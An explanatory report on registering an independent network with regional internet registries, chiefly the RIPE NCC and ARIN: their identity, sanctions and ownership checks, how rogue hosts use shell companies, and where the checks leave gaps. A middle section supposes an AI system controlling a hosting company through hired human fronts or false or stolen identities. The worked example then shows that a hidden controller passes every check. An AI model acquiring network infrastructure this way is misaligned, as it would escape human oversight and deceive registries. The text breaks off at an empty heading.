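# Registering an independent network: registry checks, shell companies and AI-directed hosting

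## What an independent network is and what it needs

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks whose operators agree to carry one another's traffic. Telephone companies, universities and cloud providers run such networks, and so do hosting companies (hosts), which rent out servers for websites, mail and software. A small host can work entirely inside a larger provider's network, using addresses borrowed from that provider. An independent network has its own number and addresses, and its operator chooses which companies connect it to the rest of the internet.

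The numbers and addresses come from five non-profit bodies, the regional internet registries. An applicant must identify itself to a registry or to a company that deals with one. Hosts that shelter criminals regularly get through this step. Natale Bianchi (2026), of the Spamhaus Project, which tracks spam and cybercrime, wrote to a policy mailing list that a large fraction of new network numbers go to "rather shady entities", and that nobody could prevent this altogether. A newer question is whether an AI system acting for itself could also get through.

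### Addresses, prefixes and routes

Every machine that the public internet can reach has an IP address, a number that other machines use to send it data. The older numbering scheme, IPv4, has 32-bit addresses. That allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries have given out nearly all of them. ARIN, the registry for the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean, now issues ordinary IPv4 addresses only from a waiting list, under its *Number Resource Policy Manual* (2026). The newer scheme, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses and no shortage.

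A prefix is a block of consecutive addresses that one network announces to others as a unit. Engineers write its size after a slash. All addresses in an IPv4 /24 share their first 24 bits and differ only in the last 8, which gives 256 addresses. A /24 is the smallest IPv4 block that ARIN ordinarily issues. Anyone who needs fewer addresses has to ask an upstream provider, a larger network that sells smaller ones their connection to the rest of the internet.

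An autonomous system (AS) is a network, or a group of networks, run by one operator, which decides its routes. Its AS number identifies it to other autonomous systems. Routers in different autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which prefixes they can reach.

In this example, a host has one AS number (AS64500), one prefix (203.0.113.0/24) and one upstream provider (AS64501). A home broadband company in another country is AS64502. Engineers reserve these numbers for examples. The host's router announces the prefix to the provider's router with the path 64500. The provider repeats the announcement to its neighbours, adding its number to the front of the path, which becomes 64501 64500. The broadband company's routers store this announcement. When a subscriber opens a website at 203.0.113.10, the routers find the matching prefix and send the data to AS64501, which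 passes it to the host. The reply leaves through the same link because the host has no other.

The registry has already recorded in a public database that AS64500 and the prefix belong to the host, and it takes no part in this process. Its record keeps the numbers unique and gives other operators somebody to contact. ARIN does not guarantee that any operator will route the addresses it issues. If the upstream provider ends the contract and stops announcing the prefix, the path disappears from routers everywhere and nobody can reach the 256 addresses, even though the registry's record is unchanged. A second upstream provider would keep the host online. Engineers call a network with two or more upstream providers multihomed.

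### The five registries

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is at the top of the system. It allocates large blocks of IP addresses and AS numbers to the five registries and never deals with users. The registries charge fees to cover their costs, and anyone may help write their policies, which participants settle by consensus. In Europe, RIPE is the open community that writes the policies, and the RIPE NCC is the association under Dutch law that applies them and keeps the records. The details in the table come from NRO's *RIR Comparative Policy Overview* (2026), which the registries publish jointly.

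| Registry | Region | Who can apply | Test for a first AS number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRINIC | Africa | Organisations or persons legally present and providing services in the region | Links to more than one other autonomous system, a unique routing policy or a technical need, now or within six months |
| APNIC | Asia and the Pacific | Organisations and individuals with a legal presence or a network in the region | Multihomed, or a need to connect with other autonomous systems |
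| ARIN | United States, Canada, parts of the Caribbean | Organisations with a legally recognised business operation in the region | None: one number on request |
| LACNIC | Latin America, parts of the Caribbean | Organisations legally constituted in the region | A need to connect with other autonomous systems, now or within six months |
| RIPE NCC | Europe, the Middle East, Central Asia | Organisations and individuals with a need in the region and an active part of the network there | Multihomed, with a new routing policy |

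The host in the example, with its single upstream provider, could therefore get its number from ARIN but would fail the RIPE NCC's test. RIPE's *Simplify assignment of first ASN* (2026) would drop that test for the first number of anyone who already holds addresses directly from the RIPE NCC. The proposal's October version had reached its last call for objections. The current test may not keep many applicants out. IPv4.Global's *RIPE 92 Policy Proposals* reports, citing the material behind the proposal, that roughly half of the RIPE NCC's AS numbers do not meet the current requirements. The figure is second-hand, and IPv4.Global is an address broker that would gain from looser rules. Still, RIPE lists as an advantage of the change that fewer people would lie to the RIPE NCC, which suggests that lying is common now.

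An organisation can be a member of a registry, a customer of a member, or neither. At the RIPE NCC, a member account is called a local internet registry (LIR), and through it an organisation receives addresses that it may use or pass on to customers. RIPE NCC's *What is an AS Number?* says that any organisation without membership can use a sponsoring LIR, a member that submits the request on the organisation's behalf and holds a contract with it. Under RIPE policy, the RIPE NCC still assigns the number to the customer, not the sponsor, so the registry receives the customer's details, but through a company that the customer pays. The NRO notes that ARIN and LACNIC will give an AS number to an organisation that is not a member.

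Finally, an organisation can use a few of its provider's addresses. It then doesn't deal with the registry, though its name may still appear in the registry's records. Under ARIN's rules, a provider that assigns a customer eight or more IPv4 addresses must publish the customer's name within seven days, with an exception for residential customers.

### What a host needs, and who supplies it

Registering a network only creates an entry in a database. To sell hosting, the operator needs six things, most of which come from companies unrelated to a registry.

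| What the host needs | Who supplies it | What a registry controls |
|---|---|---|
| A legal person or a named human to sign contracts | The state, through its company register or identity papers | Whom it accepts as an applicant |
| An AS number | A registry, directly or through a member | Issue and withdrawal |
| Addresses | A registry, a member, an upstream provider, or a broker that sells or rents them | The official record, which may not show who rents |
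| An upstream provider | A larger network, under a private contract | Nothing |
| Machines in a data centre | The host itself, or a company that rents out space or servers | Nothing |
| A means of payment | A bank, a card company or a cryptocurrency service | Nothing |

How much a registry can see of a network depends on how the operator obtains its hardware, connections and addresses. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025), written for Spamhaus, compares two criminal hosts in the Netherlands. One owned its building and hardware, had several upstream providers and got its addresses directly from the RIPE NCC, which therefore had a direct relationship with it. The other, now gone, kept its servers in someone else's data centre, bought its connection through that data centre's operator and rented addresses from several brokers. In that case the RIPE NCC dealt, at best, with the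 brokers. Arnold found that some brokers keep their registry entries so poorly that neither the customer nor the broker is visible in them.

Suppliers outside the registry's control can check customers themselves. In *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies urge internet providers to collect proof of identity and bank details from new customers, for instance by taking a one-cent payment. The payment helps because a bank has usually identified the sender.

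### Rogue hosts and shell companies

A rogue host is a hosting company that knowingly keeps abusive customers online and ignores complaints about them. Rogue hosts advertise their service as "bulletproof hosting", and customers use it for phishing pages, servers that control malware, and sites where extortionists publish stolen files, among other things. CISA and its partners reserve the term for providers that knowingly and intentionally market their infrastructure to cybercriminals. Spamhaus's definition, which Arnold uses, also includes providers that only tacitly decline to disconnect them. A host that advertises on a criminal forum meets both definitions, while one that never answers its mail might meet only the wider one. An outsider would struggle to tell the second host from one with an understaffed complaints desk, because the difference is whether the host knows about the abuse,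 which is hard to prove.

Such a host wants a number of its own in large part because of complaints. Someone who traces an attack to an address looks it up in a registry's database and writes to the abuse contact listed there. ARIN and the RIPE NCC both require such a contact and, according to the NRO, test it every year. If the host borrows its addresses, the complaint may well go to the provider that lent them, which has other customers to protect and good reason to drop the host. A host that holds the number and the prefix itself receives the complaints about its customers and can delete them.

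A complainant can go to the companies that supply the host, but this may achieve little. In Arnold's sketch, the data centre refers investigators to the customer who rents the space, that customer refers them to the server's owner, and the owner knows his client only by an e-mail address and a cryptocurrency wallet. The upstream provider replies that it only moves packets.

A new AS number also has no history. Security companies give each number a reputation, and some defenders block all traffic from a bad one. CISA and its partners warn that a rogue host can get a new number within days and move the same addresses to it. Bianchi describes how Spamhaus inspects every new number, asking whether the company's data are open, where the company is, and who its upstream providers are. Having its own number also makes it easier for others to block all of a rogue host's customers at once, and many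 rogue hosts now operate without one. According to Arnold, most of those that Spamhaus tracks assemble their service from rented parts. *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by Intel 471, a firm that monitors criminal markets, traced one long-running operation across 19 different hosting companies.

However they build their networks, rogue hosts make heavy use of shell companies, which are registered companies with little or no business of their own. People also form shell companies for lawful purposes, such as holding a property, but rogue hosts use them to hide who controls a network. A company's beneficial owner is the person who actually owns or controls it, but a shell company's contracts usually carry somebody else's name. Arnold reports a growing number of shell companies in Britain and the United States, where a new company attracts less suspicion than one on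 a well-known offshore island.

### Three cases of AI direction

An AI-directed entity is a company or network in which an AI system, rather than a human owner, makes the decisions, even if humans sign the papers. It would need the same AS number, addresses, connection and machines as any other host. It could differ from other hosts in the name on its contracts and the account that pays, and there are three cases to distinguish.

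In the simplest case, a human owner uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agent might fill in the forms, configure the routers and answer the mail. The owner has signed, pays the bills, can stop the agent and answers for what it does, so this is automated hosting and not yet AI direction. Registries already accept some automation. RIPE NCC's *Autonomous System Numbers* points those who file requests for many members to an interface that lets their software file them. The line between automated hosting and AI direction is not sharp, because an owner who approves every proposal unread is still the owner on paper while the agent in effect makes the decisions.

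An AI system might instead pay humans to sign and act for it, such as a company director and a server technician. These people would know they were working for an AI system. To a registry, this would look much like a shell company with a hired director who has real identity papers. An investigator would ordinarily expect to find a human beneficial owner behind the director, but here there would be none. The AI system would depend on people who could quit, take the money or go to the police.

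The remaining case is an AI system with no knowing human helper. People may still do work for it, such as entering a company in a register or plugging in cables, but they believe it is an ordinary customer with people behind it. Under current law an AI system is neither a natural nor a legal person, and all five registries deal only with persons and organisations. It could therefore apply only under a false identity, a stolen one, or the name of a company whose real controller nobody had tried to identify.

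## What the RIPE NCC checks before and after it registers a network

An applicant using a false identity, a stolen identity or a shell company would face the same checks as an honest applicant. *Due Diligence for the Quality of the RIPE NCC Registration Data* (RIPE NCC, ripe-863, 20 July 2026) lists those checks. The RIPE NCC describes the list as a minimum, so its staff may ask for more. Every applicant must be a natural or legal person, have signed a contract with either the RIPE NCC or a sponsoring LIR, and meet RIPE's criteria for the number or addresses it wants.

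### Who applies, and who signs

A private individual can register a network. The RIPE NCC must verify the person's identity before signing a contract, and it normally accepts a passport or identity card as proof. For countries such as the UK, where people may have no official identity document, it also lists a driving licence with a photograph, a birth certificate and a notary's declaration. Some of these are much weaker proof than others. A birth certificate, for example, is little evidence that the person submitting it is the person it names.

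For a company, the RIPE NCC must verify that the state has established or registered it, usually from a recent extract of the national trade register. It must also verify that an authorised representative approves the application. The signatory gives their name and position in the company, and the RIPE NCC may ask for official papers showing that someone in that position can sign. If it doubts what it has received, it may ask for notarised copies, information from third parties or proof of the signatory's identity.

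An individual always has to prove their identity, but a company's signatory has to do so only if the RIPE NCC asks. According to the RIPE NCC's comparison of the old and new texts, the old one said that in cases of doubt it "will request proof of identity of the signing person", while the new one only reserves the right to request it. But the new text also gives the RIPE NCC an express right to demand notarisation.

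The RIPE NCC does not sign contracts with businesses that have no legal identity separate from their owners, such as some partnerships. A partner can sign personally instead and add the firm's name after "trading as". If two or more widely recognised states claim a territory, the RIPE NCC may accept registration papers from whichever of them the applicant chooses. It may ask a company in a self-proclaimed state for additional papers, such as the company's articles and proof of the representative's identity.

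Commercial suppliers do much of the checking. In *KYC at the RIPE NCC*, the RIPE NCC's chief registry officer, Gabor de Wit (2025), names iDenfy for identity documents and Altares Dun & Bradstreet for company records. iDenfy checks both the document and the person presenting it. The RIPE NCC uses Dun & Bradstreet's company data alongside national business registers to confirm that an applicant exists. De Wit says the RIPE NCC buys these services because a registry could never employ enough people to do the work equally well.

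Before it used iDenfy, the RIPE NCC regularly received suspicious identity documents, according to *Using Third Parties to Automate Our Due Diligence* (2021) by Felipe Victolla Silveira, then a senior manager there. Some had a celebrity's face as the passport photograph, while others were convincing enough to need a specialist. The RIPE NCC had sent only suspicious documents for expert analysis, but it planned to have iDenfy's software check all of them. iDenfy would delete each document within 14 days and pass on only the information that the RIPE NCC has to keep, so an investigator a year later would probably find the result of the check but not a copy of the passport.

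### Sanctions, and whether anyone screens the owners

As an association under Dutch law, the RIPE NCC must comply with Dutch and EU sanctions. Its software checks names from Dun & Bradstreet's records against a Dow Jones database of sanctioned people and companies, politically exposed persons and other high-risk parties. Victolla Silveira explains that Dow Jones also researches companies and individuals related to each sanctioned entity and links them to it. Under ripe-863, a possible match starts an audit. If the audit confirms the match, the RIPE NCC may suspend its services, and the holder may send evidence that it is not on the sanctions list.

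The person who controls a shell company seldom signs anything, so it matters whose names go into this comparison. In 2021 the RIPE NCC had to check everyone on a member's board and any company or person with shares in the member, according to Victolla Silveira. He wrote that this covered 20,000 members and another 20,000 customers with independent addresses. His 16 September 2021 announcement to members contains the same list. Erik Bais quoted it in full on a public mailing list when he asked where the suppliers would keep the data.

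The current document, ripe-863, is narrower. In it, the RIPE NCC commits to checking all signing parties and, where these are companies, their authorised representatives. It does not mention shareholders or non-signing directors. The previous version did not specify whose names the RIPE NCC would check, so the 2026 text does not remove an earlier written commitment.

Both accounts can be accurate, because ripe-863 sets a minimum and the RIPE NCC already exceeds it elsewhere. For instance, after registration, ripe-863 requires a new sanctions check only when a holder asks for a change or the RIPE NCC has reason to suspect one is needed, but de Wit describes continuous screening. The RIPE NCC may well still screen shareholders where Dun & Bradstreet has their names, but no current rule requires it to, and de Wit doesn't mention shareholders when describing the questions it asks new members.

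Even the 2021 version would not identify who owns a company, because it checks the shareholders recorded by a company register or data firm against a list. Someone holding shares on another person's behalf passes if neither name is on the list or linked to an entry there. Neither ripe-863 nor de Wit's article mentions asking applicants to declare a beneficial owner.

### False papers and the five-year ban

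The July document adds a section on false data. If the RIPE NCC finds that somebody has given it fraudulent documents, before or after registration, it reports this to the authorities and refuses to contract with that party or provide services to it. It also refuses applications by or for anyone who supplied the false data or took part in supplying it. The refusal lasts five years from the day the RIPE NCC received the documents or, for an expelled member, from the end of the contract. It ends early if the charges are dismissed or lead to an acquittal.

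The ban applies to people as well as companies, so a banned director cannot return with a new company. But the RIPE NCC can enforce this only if it recognises the person, and it has no name to match if the new company has a different director.

The RIPE NCC rarely uses these powers. Its managing director, Holen (2026), told members in *Report from the RIPE NCC* that in 2025 it blocked one membership application and ended three members' contracts over untruthful information. It also made 19 reports to the police and issued 13 official warnings. It opened 874 new LIR accounts and cancelled 655 applications for one. Holen gives no reasons for the cancellations, and some applicants may have lost interest or never sent the papers. The four cases of proven untruth might mean that few applicants lie, or equally that the checks seldom detect lies. The second reading fits one argument for the pending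 proposal on first AS numbers, that dropping the need test would make people less likely to lie.

### Membership and sponsorship compared

Many organisations register through a sponsoring LIR and never become members. *Making Resource Holders Easier to Identify* (Marco Schmidt, 2026) reports around 18,000 members and 14,000 sponsored customers among the companies and other legal organisations in the RIPE Database whose registration numbers the RIPE NCC publishes.

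| | Member with its own LIR account | Customer of a sponsoring LIR |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | With the RIPE NCC | With the sponsor, and the RIPE NCC must receive it |
| Papers | Proof of identity, or a trade-register extract | The same |
| Who answers for the checks | The RIPE NCC | The sponsor, though the RIPE NCC compares the details with its outside data |
| What it can obtain | AS number, IPv6 addresses, a place on the IPv4 waiting list | AS number, independent IPv6 addresses |
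| Who can end the arrangement | The member, or the RIPE NCC on set grounds | The sponsor as well, in some cases instantly |

When a network is registered through a sponsor, de Wit says, the sponsor is ultimately responsible for knowing its customer and should follow the RIPE NCC's own principles, "but there is no formal policy (yet)" to ensure it. He would like more formal requirements. The RIPE NCC still demands evidence that the customer exists and may contact whoever appears to have signed, but no rule ensures that the sponsor gathers the information only it is in a position to get. The sponsor talks to the customer, takes its money and could ask what the network is for, but it would lose the sale if it turned the customer away because of the answer.

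An LIR that becomes uneasy about a customer can end its sponsorship of the customer's independent addresses at once, using a new online form that the RIPE NCC (2025) announced to members in November 2025. The customer then needs another contract, because the RIPE NCC registers resources only to people and organisations that have one.

### What an applicant must qualify for

The RIPE NCC checks an applicant's need as well as its identity. For an AS number, the applicant must show that its network is multihomed and submit its new routing policy, which states which routes it will accept from its neighbours and announce to them. The applicant writes this policy in a formal language that the RIPE Database uses. The RIPE NCC may ask for details of the network and supporting documents.

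Scarcity is no longer a reason for the test. According to the RIPE proposal to drop it for an applicant's first number, the RIPE NCC has assigned under 25,000 of the newer, longer AS numbers in 20 years. Even if all five registries assigned them at that pace, the pool would last more than 30,000 years. Under the proposal, addresses that an applicant holds only temporarily would not count, and the applicant could not already have an ordinary AS number. Holders would still have to register a routing policy once they used the number, but the RIPE NCC does not expect to check this proactively. It intends to follow up on anyone who repeatedly requests a first number and then returns it or transfers it away.

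Bianchi of Spamhaus asked for another argument to be added to the list of those against the change. He wrote that people who monitor networks for abuse have to do a little analysis for every new AS number. Removing the need test would shift a small part of the work from the registry to them.

IPv6 addresses are easy to get. A member's first block can be as large as a /29, which has room for 524,288 customer networks of /48 each. A proposal to raise the limit to a /28 was withdrawn in February 2026, according to the RIPE NCC's *Archived Policy Proposals*. Non-members can get independent IPv6 addresses through a sponsor, under a policy that has a revision RIPE put out for review in August 2026. If the AS number proposal passes, an IPv6 block from the RIPE NCC would meet its requirement to hold addresses, so a new host could get both the block and an AS number without showing that it needs a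 second upstream provider.

The RIPE NCC gives each LIR one /24 of IPv4 addresses from a waiting list, and only if that LIR has never received an IPv4 allocation from the RIPE NCC before. The limit applies per LIR account, not per member, so a company that can afford several accounts may collect a block for each, as Antony Gollan explains on RIPE Labs, the RIPE NCC's site for articles.

In its December 2025 member update, the RIPE NCC (2025) counted 925 LIRs in the queue, and the first in line had waited 563 days. By February 2026 the queue had fallen to 773 LIRs and the wait to 472 days, but in May they rose again to 841 and 536. The RIPE NCC's August 2026 update counted 757 LIRs, the first of which had waited 467 days, or about 15 months.

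The supply depends on other networks giving up their addresses or losing them. In 2023 CircleID's *RIPE NCC IPv4 Waiting List* reported that most of the blocks came from deregistrations, mainly because of a campaign to verify old registrations, and that the supply would probably shrink to very little once the campaign ended. The supply has not shrunk so far. By Holen's count, the RIPE NCC handed out 723 blocks in 2025, slightly faster than the 300 per half-year it expected in 2023.

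Few hosts would wait 15 months for 256 addresses. The 723 blocks total 185,088 addresses, while holders in the region transferred about 16.5 million IPv4 addresses among themselves in 2025, including through mergers and acquisitions. For a transfer, the RIPE NCC again checks both parties' legal existence, authority to sign and sanctions status, and confirms that the seller is the legitimate holder. Someone who rents addresses from a broker does not go through these checks, because the registered holder stays the same.

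### A new company applies

Example Hosting Ltd, a hypothetical company that is three weeks old, applies for RIPE NCC membership because it wants an LIR account, an IPv6 block and an AS number. Ms A, its only director, signs the application. Mr B owns all the shares on paper. A third person, C, provides the money and tells Ms A what to do, but C's name is on no document.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
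|---|---|---|
| Trade-register extract, compared with the business register and Dun & Bradstreet | The company exists under this name, number and address | Whether it has staff, premises or any business |
| Ms A's name and position | The company's papers allow her to sign | Whether she takes the decisions |
| Ms A's passport through iDenfy, if the RIPE NCC asks for it | The passport is valid and she is its holder | Whom she works for |
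| Names compared with Dow Jones data | The company and Ms A, and perhaps Mr B, are not under sanctions | Anyone whose name the RIPE NCC does not have |
| Ability to pay the membership fee | The RIPE NCC can expect its money | Where the money comes from |
| Routing policy and plans for the network | The plan meets the criteria | Who the customers will be |

If C were not involved, and Ms A and Mr B were a couple starting a small hosting business with their savings, every row would be the same. The RIPE NCC could ask Ms A more about the network, but the answers would come from her in either case, and in the original case C could have prepared them.

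The company may face a delay if it is too new to have a Dun & Bradstreet entry. According to Victolla Silveira, the data firm then tries to find the missing information itself and, if it fails, contacts the company, provided that the RIPE NCC has permission to pass on the contact details. The company may refuse, but the RIPE NCC must then complete its checks another way before it can approve a request. The criteria set no minimum age or trading history, so they do not bar a newly formed company.

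If Example Hosting had applied through a sponsor, the extract, the signature and the outside databases would have played the same part. The only added chance of discovery would have been that the sponsor asked who was paying. No policy specifies what a sponsor must ask, so how likely that is depends on which sponsor the company picks.

### Monitoring after registration

If the RIPE NCC accepts the company, it publishes the company's legal name, its country and the resources it holds. Since 30 April 2026, the public record has also included the company's official registration number, in a field called "reg-nr", as the RIPE NCC announced in *Making Resource Holders Easier to Identify*. The RIPE NCC had long kept these numbers internally. It had them for about 99% of the holders that are legal entities, according to the proposal to publish them, *Improving Identification of RIPE NCC Members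 and Independent Resource Holders*.

Names alone did not reliably identify companies, because two companies can have similar or identical names, and a name in Cyrillic or Arabic script can be spelled several ways in Latin letters. With the registration number and the country code, an outsider can find the right entry in the national company register and see what it makes public, which in the example might be the names of Ms A and Mr B. According to Schmidt, more than 32,000 records in over 130 economies have a number. The RIPE NCC marks the field "not applicable" for private individuals and does not publish the numbers of sole traders. Staff typed in many of the older numbers by hand, so Schmidt expects some errors to remain.

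De Wit says the RIPE NCC also receives alerts from Dun & Bradstreet when a member's name, legal address or registration number changes, or when there is a merger or acquisition. The RIPE NCC planned in 2025 to extend the alerts to sponsored customers. In the example, if Mr B sold his shares to somebody new, all three details could stay the same. The RIPE NCC has procedures for reporting acquisitions, but if nobody reported this one, it would depend on Dun & Bradstreet to notice the sale.

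The RIPE NCC also runs assisted registry checks, in which a member reviews its details online and then goes through them with staff on a call or in person at an event. The check covers the member's legal name, address, contacts and resources, and whether the routes it announces agree with those it has registered. The RIPE NCC completed 2,825 of these checks in 2025, roughly one for every seven members, up from 2,445 the year before. A long silence from a member usually prompts a check, so the checks are good at finding neglected records, but a shell company that answers its mail would seldom trigger one.

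Suspicious cases go through a different process, in which a monitoring team audits account histories, follows up alerts and reverses unauthorised changes. Much of the team's effort goes into theft, when an outsider uses forged papers to take over someone else's addresses. Holen reports 220 such hijack investigations in 2025. The holders of a stolen block have the most reason to complain, and they can prove who they are. When a shell company applies in its own name, there is no such victim to alert the registry.

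De Wit concedes that the RIPE NCC lacks much of the information that would help it protect legacy addresses, which organisations received before the present registry system existed. Holders of these addresses also have more freedom under RIPE policy.

### Closing a member

The RIPE NCC's strongest sanction is to end the contract and withdraw the resources. Its *Closure of Members, Deregistration of Internet Resources and Legacy Internet Resources* (ripe-858, 2026) sets out separate grounds and procedures for closing a membership, deregistering resources and ending contracts for legacy addresses.

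How quickly the RIPE NCC can end a member's contract depends on the reason. An earlier version of the closure procedure gives three months' notice to a member that breaks RIPE policies or the RIPE NCC's procedures, and ripe-858 keeps this ground for termination under the same section number. An amendment to the version before ripe-858 added the word "repeatedly". The RIPE NCC explained that the old wording suggested a member could lose its contract for giving out addresses against policy even if it had not done so repeatedly. According to the RIPE NCC's notice of the latest changes, a member that fails to submit a valid trade-register extract faces immediate termination. The standard contract also allows termination for falsified or misleading data, or for repeatedly supplying incorrect data. A shell company is therefore in more immediate danger of termination if it loses its entry in the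 company register than if it breaks an addressing rule once.

In practice, when the RIPE NCC initiates a closure, it is usually because the member has not paid. Of 1,218 closures in 2025, members requested 1,031 and the RIPE NCC initiated 187. Of those 187, 172 were for non-payment and three were for untruthful information. The rest involved bankruptcy or members who did not respond. None were for abuse by a member's customers, and whether that should be a reason for closure has long been disputed.

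Closure also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. When an LIR closes, the RIPE NCC automatically deregisters the addresses the LIR had assigned to customers from its own blocks. Under RIPE NCC's *What happens to my PA address space*, the closing LIR is responsible for telling those customers that they must renumber their networks immediately. Customers with independent addresses, which are registered in their own names, need a new sponsor instead.

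## What ARIN checks, and how it differs from the RIPE NCC

If C had told Ms A to form Example Hosting in Delaware, the company would apply to ARIN, a Virginia non-profit corporation, and face different checks. Two documents would govern its application: ARIN's policy manual, which sets out who qualifies for which resources, and the Registration Services Agreement, the contract that new holders sign. The current version of the manual took effect on 3 March 2026, as ARIN policy analyst Diego (2026) announced in *NRPM 2026.1*.

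ARIN asks newcomers for less evidence about their networks than the RIPE NCC does. It also has no system of sponsors, so it contracts directly with everyone it gives an AS number.

### The organisation record

The applicant opens an online account, enters its contacts and then creates an organisation record, called an Org ID. ARIN attaches every number and address block it issues to such a record. According to ARIN's *Organization Identifiers (Org IDs)*, the applicant pays a fee and gives its legal name and postal address. It can submit the request through a web form or its own software. Staff reply within two business days and approve the record only after the applicant has signed the contract under the same legal name. They do not accept requests from third parties.

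ARIN requires an active business legally formed in its region. It may ask for documents showing that the business is officially registered, and Canadian applicants must always give a tax or business number. ARIN's guide for newcomers describes proof of business registration or identity documents as typical. Applicants making larger requests may also have to supply network details or a business plan, both of which are listed in ARIN's *Get Started*. The RIPE NCC publishes a minimum list of checks, while ARIN's instructions give its staff more choice over what to check.

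An individual can have an Org ID, but only as a business. Individuals are eligible if they meet the legal requirements of the place where they do business, and ARIN asks both organisations and individuals for a signed contract, according to its *Agreements* page. A sole trader should therefore qualify, but a hobbyist with a passport and no business probably would not, although the RIPE NCC would accept one. ARIN issues resources to the organisation, not to the person representing it, so the contact person for a failed company has no right to sell or keep its addresses.

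ARIN's manual requires each organisation to name contacts for administration, technical matters, network operations and abuse. A contact can be a role, such as "abuse desk", rather than a named person. ARIN e-mails these contacts once a year, and they have 60 days to confirm or correct their details. If staff conclude that a contact is permanently abandoned or otherwise illegitimate, they mark it invalid. An organisation with no valid contacts keeps its number and addresses, but it can use its online account only to pay bills and update contacts.

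### Who signs, and who owns the company

An authorised officer signs the contract, giving a name, a title and contact details. Since February 2025, ARIN may also require the signer to join a video call. ARIN (2025) said the call would confirm the signer's identity and authority to act for the company, and that ARIN might refuse an applicant it could not verify.

ARIN staff use the call only for requests they have flagged, and the signer must show a government photo ID, according to *Safeguarding Registry Integrity* by Sweeting (2025), ARIN's chief experience officer. He was concerned, among other things, about the growing number of applications for IPv4 addresses from organisations that use registered agents, which are companies that accept official mail for others. Many honest companies use them too, so an agent alone is weak evidence of fraud.

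In April 2025, Preston Ursini suggested in a policy discussion that ARIN collect a copy of an identity document from everyone who signs the contract for a new Org ID. Curran (2025), ARIN's president, noted that its anti-fraud practices already included checks of government-issued ID. But according to Sweeting's account two months later, ARIN makes these checks only on flagged requests and in audits. A company's signer may therefore never have to show a passport, as is also the case at the RIPE NCC.

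Someone using a stolen passport would find a live call harder to pass than a document upload. The call would be less effective at exposing C, because Ms A is a real person with genuine papers who is entitled to sign.

Neither the manual nor the contract requires applicants to disclose their owners. The closest provision is the transfer clause in the contract, ARIN's *Registration Services Agreement* (2016). Under this clause, a merger, acquisition or sale that changes the holder's controlling interest counts as a transfer of the contract and requires ARIN's written permission. Later versions kept the clause. Version 13 changed one section, on property rights, according to *New ARIN RSA*, a message to NANOG's mailing list for network operators. Version 14 only added a right for holders to leave if new terms harm them, according to Curran's *New ARIN Registration Services Agreement* (2025).

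If Mr B sold all his shares to a stranger, Example Hosting would therefore have to ask ARIN first. But ARIN never recorded Mr B as the owner, so it would have no earlier name to compare with the new owner's. C's control would not trigger the clause, because C has controlled the company since its first day and no transaction has changed that.

### The tie to the region

Anyone can form a Delaware company from abroad, so requiring an organisation to be legally formed in the region is a weak test of whether it operates there. ARIN's manual contains a much stricter test, but it applies only when an organisation cites its needs outside the region to justify more resources.

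In that case the organisation must show "a real and substantial connection with the ARIN region". Incorporation there isn't enough by itself, and neither is a registered office with no other business purpose. The organisation can point to working premises, staff, assets, local customers, regular meetings or investors in the region, and ARIN alone decides how much weight to give each. The organisation must also be using resources of the same type in the region already, which for IPv4 means at least a /22 (1,024 addresses).

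If a request to ARIN relies on needs in another registry's region, an officer must attest that the organisation has not used the same services and facilities to justify a request there. This is the only attestation the current manual prescribes. ARIN may ask for a list of the organisation's holdings in the other region if it has factual reasons to. If the statement proves false, ARIN can show that a named officer made it, but the attestation gives ARIN no new evidence about the network.

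A small shell company would seldom face the stricter test, because it can get its first resources without justifying any use abroad. One threat Sweeting lists is customers from outside the region who create an Org ID, supposedly to expand into the region. ARIN found that about 30% of them announced its resources outside the region within 60 days. In June 2026, a draft to change the minimum criteria for use outside the region was pending, according to ARIN (2026).

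### AS numbers and addresses

ARIN issues a first AS number on request, but for a second the organisation must show that it needs a unique routing policy or has another technical reason. ARIN used to require organisations to show need for the first number as well. In April 2022, its Advisory Council was still recommending text under which ARIN would issue numbers "based on current need" (ARIN, 2022). The present rule is less strict than the change pending at RIPE, which would still require an applicant to hold addresses first.

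The limit of one number applies to each organisation, so someone who controls five companies could request five numbers. Because ARIN does not ask about owners, it would have to work out from other evidence that the companies belonged together.

A new hosting company that passes addresses on to customers meets ARIN's criteria for IPv6 without describing its network. ARIN treats such a company as an internet provider, and a provider qualifies for IPv6 if it could qualify for IPv4. Every provider without IPv4 addresses from ARIN qualifies for a /24 of them. The usual smallest IPv6 block, a /32, has room for 65,536 customer networks of /48 each.

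A host that qualifies for IPv4 addresses only joins ARIN's waiting list, which is more generous than the RIPE NCC's but has more conditions.

| | ARIN waiting list | RIPE NCC waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Largest block | /22 (1,024 addresses), with a plan for using it over 24 months | /24 (256 addresses) |
| Who cannot join | Organisations with more than a /20 (4,096 addresses), and some that recently transferred addresses | An LIR that has already received an IPv4 allocation from the RIPE NCC |
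| Second block | Possible, 90 days after the first, if the organisation has used its existing addresses efficiently | None for the same LIR |

ARIN also bars the recipient from transferring the addresses for five years, except in a merger, acquisition or reorganisation. This makes the list less attractive to someone who only wants to sell addresses, but it does not affect a rogue host that wants to use them.

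Separately from the waiting list, ARIN reserved about 4.2 million IPv4 addresses for organisations that are deploying IPv6 and still need some IPv4 to communicate with older networks. An applicant with an immediate need of this kind can get a /24, and ARIN staff judge the justification. Sweeting calls the policy "highly abused". Some holders lease the addresses out or pass them to customers, while others announce them outside the region or use them without IPv6. A draft policy in ARIN's June 2026 update would restrict the reserve to use in the region.

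A host that does not want to wait can buy addresses. If it has none from ARIN, it may receive a /24 by transfer without showing need. For a larger block, it must document that it will use at least half within 24 months. The buyer signs the contract, and an officer of the seller must sign a form before a notary, who normally checks the signer's identity. This protects owners against thieves who try to sell their addresses, but the buyer faces no equivalent check.

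Users can also rent addresses through a provider or broker, which acts as the intermediary with ARIN. The provider or broker can record a customer by name alone, in what ARIN calls a simple reassignment. For a detailed reassignment, the customer must already have an organisation record with at least one validated contact. In *ARIN ORG ID for non-ARIN region company*, Sweeting (2022) wrote that ARIN would create such a record for a company outside its region that was receiving addresses from a provider, for a $50 fee and a signed contract. A foreign customer may therefore have a contract with ARIN even though ARIN did not choose it as a customer.

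### The contract and the power to revoke

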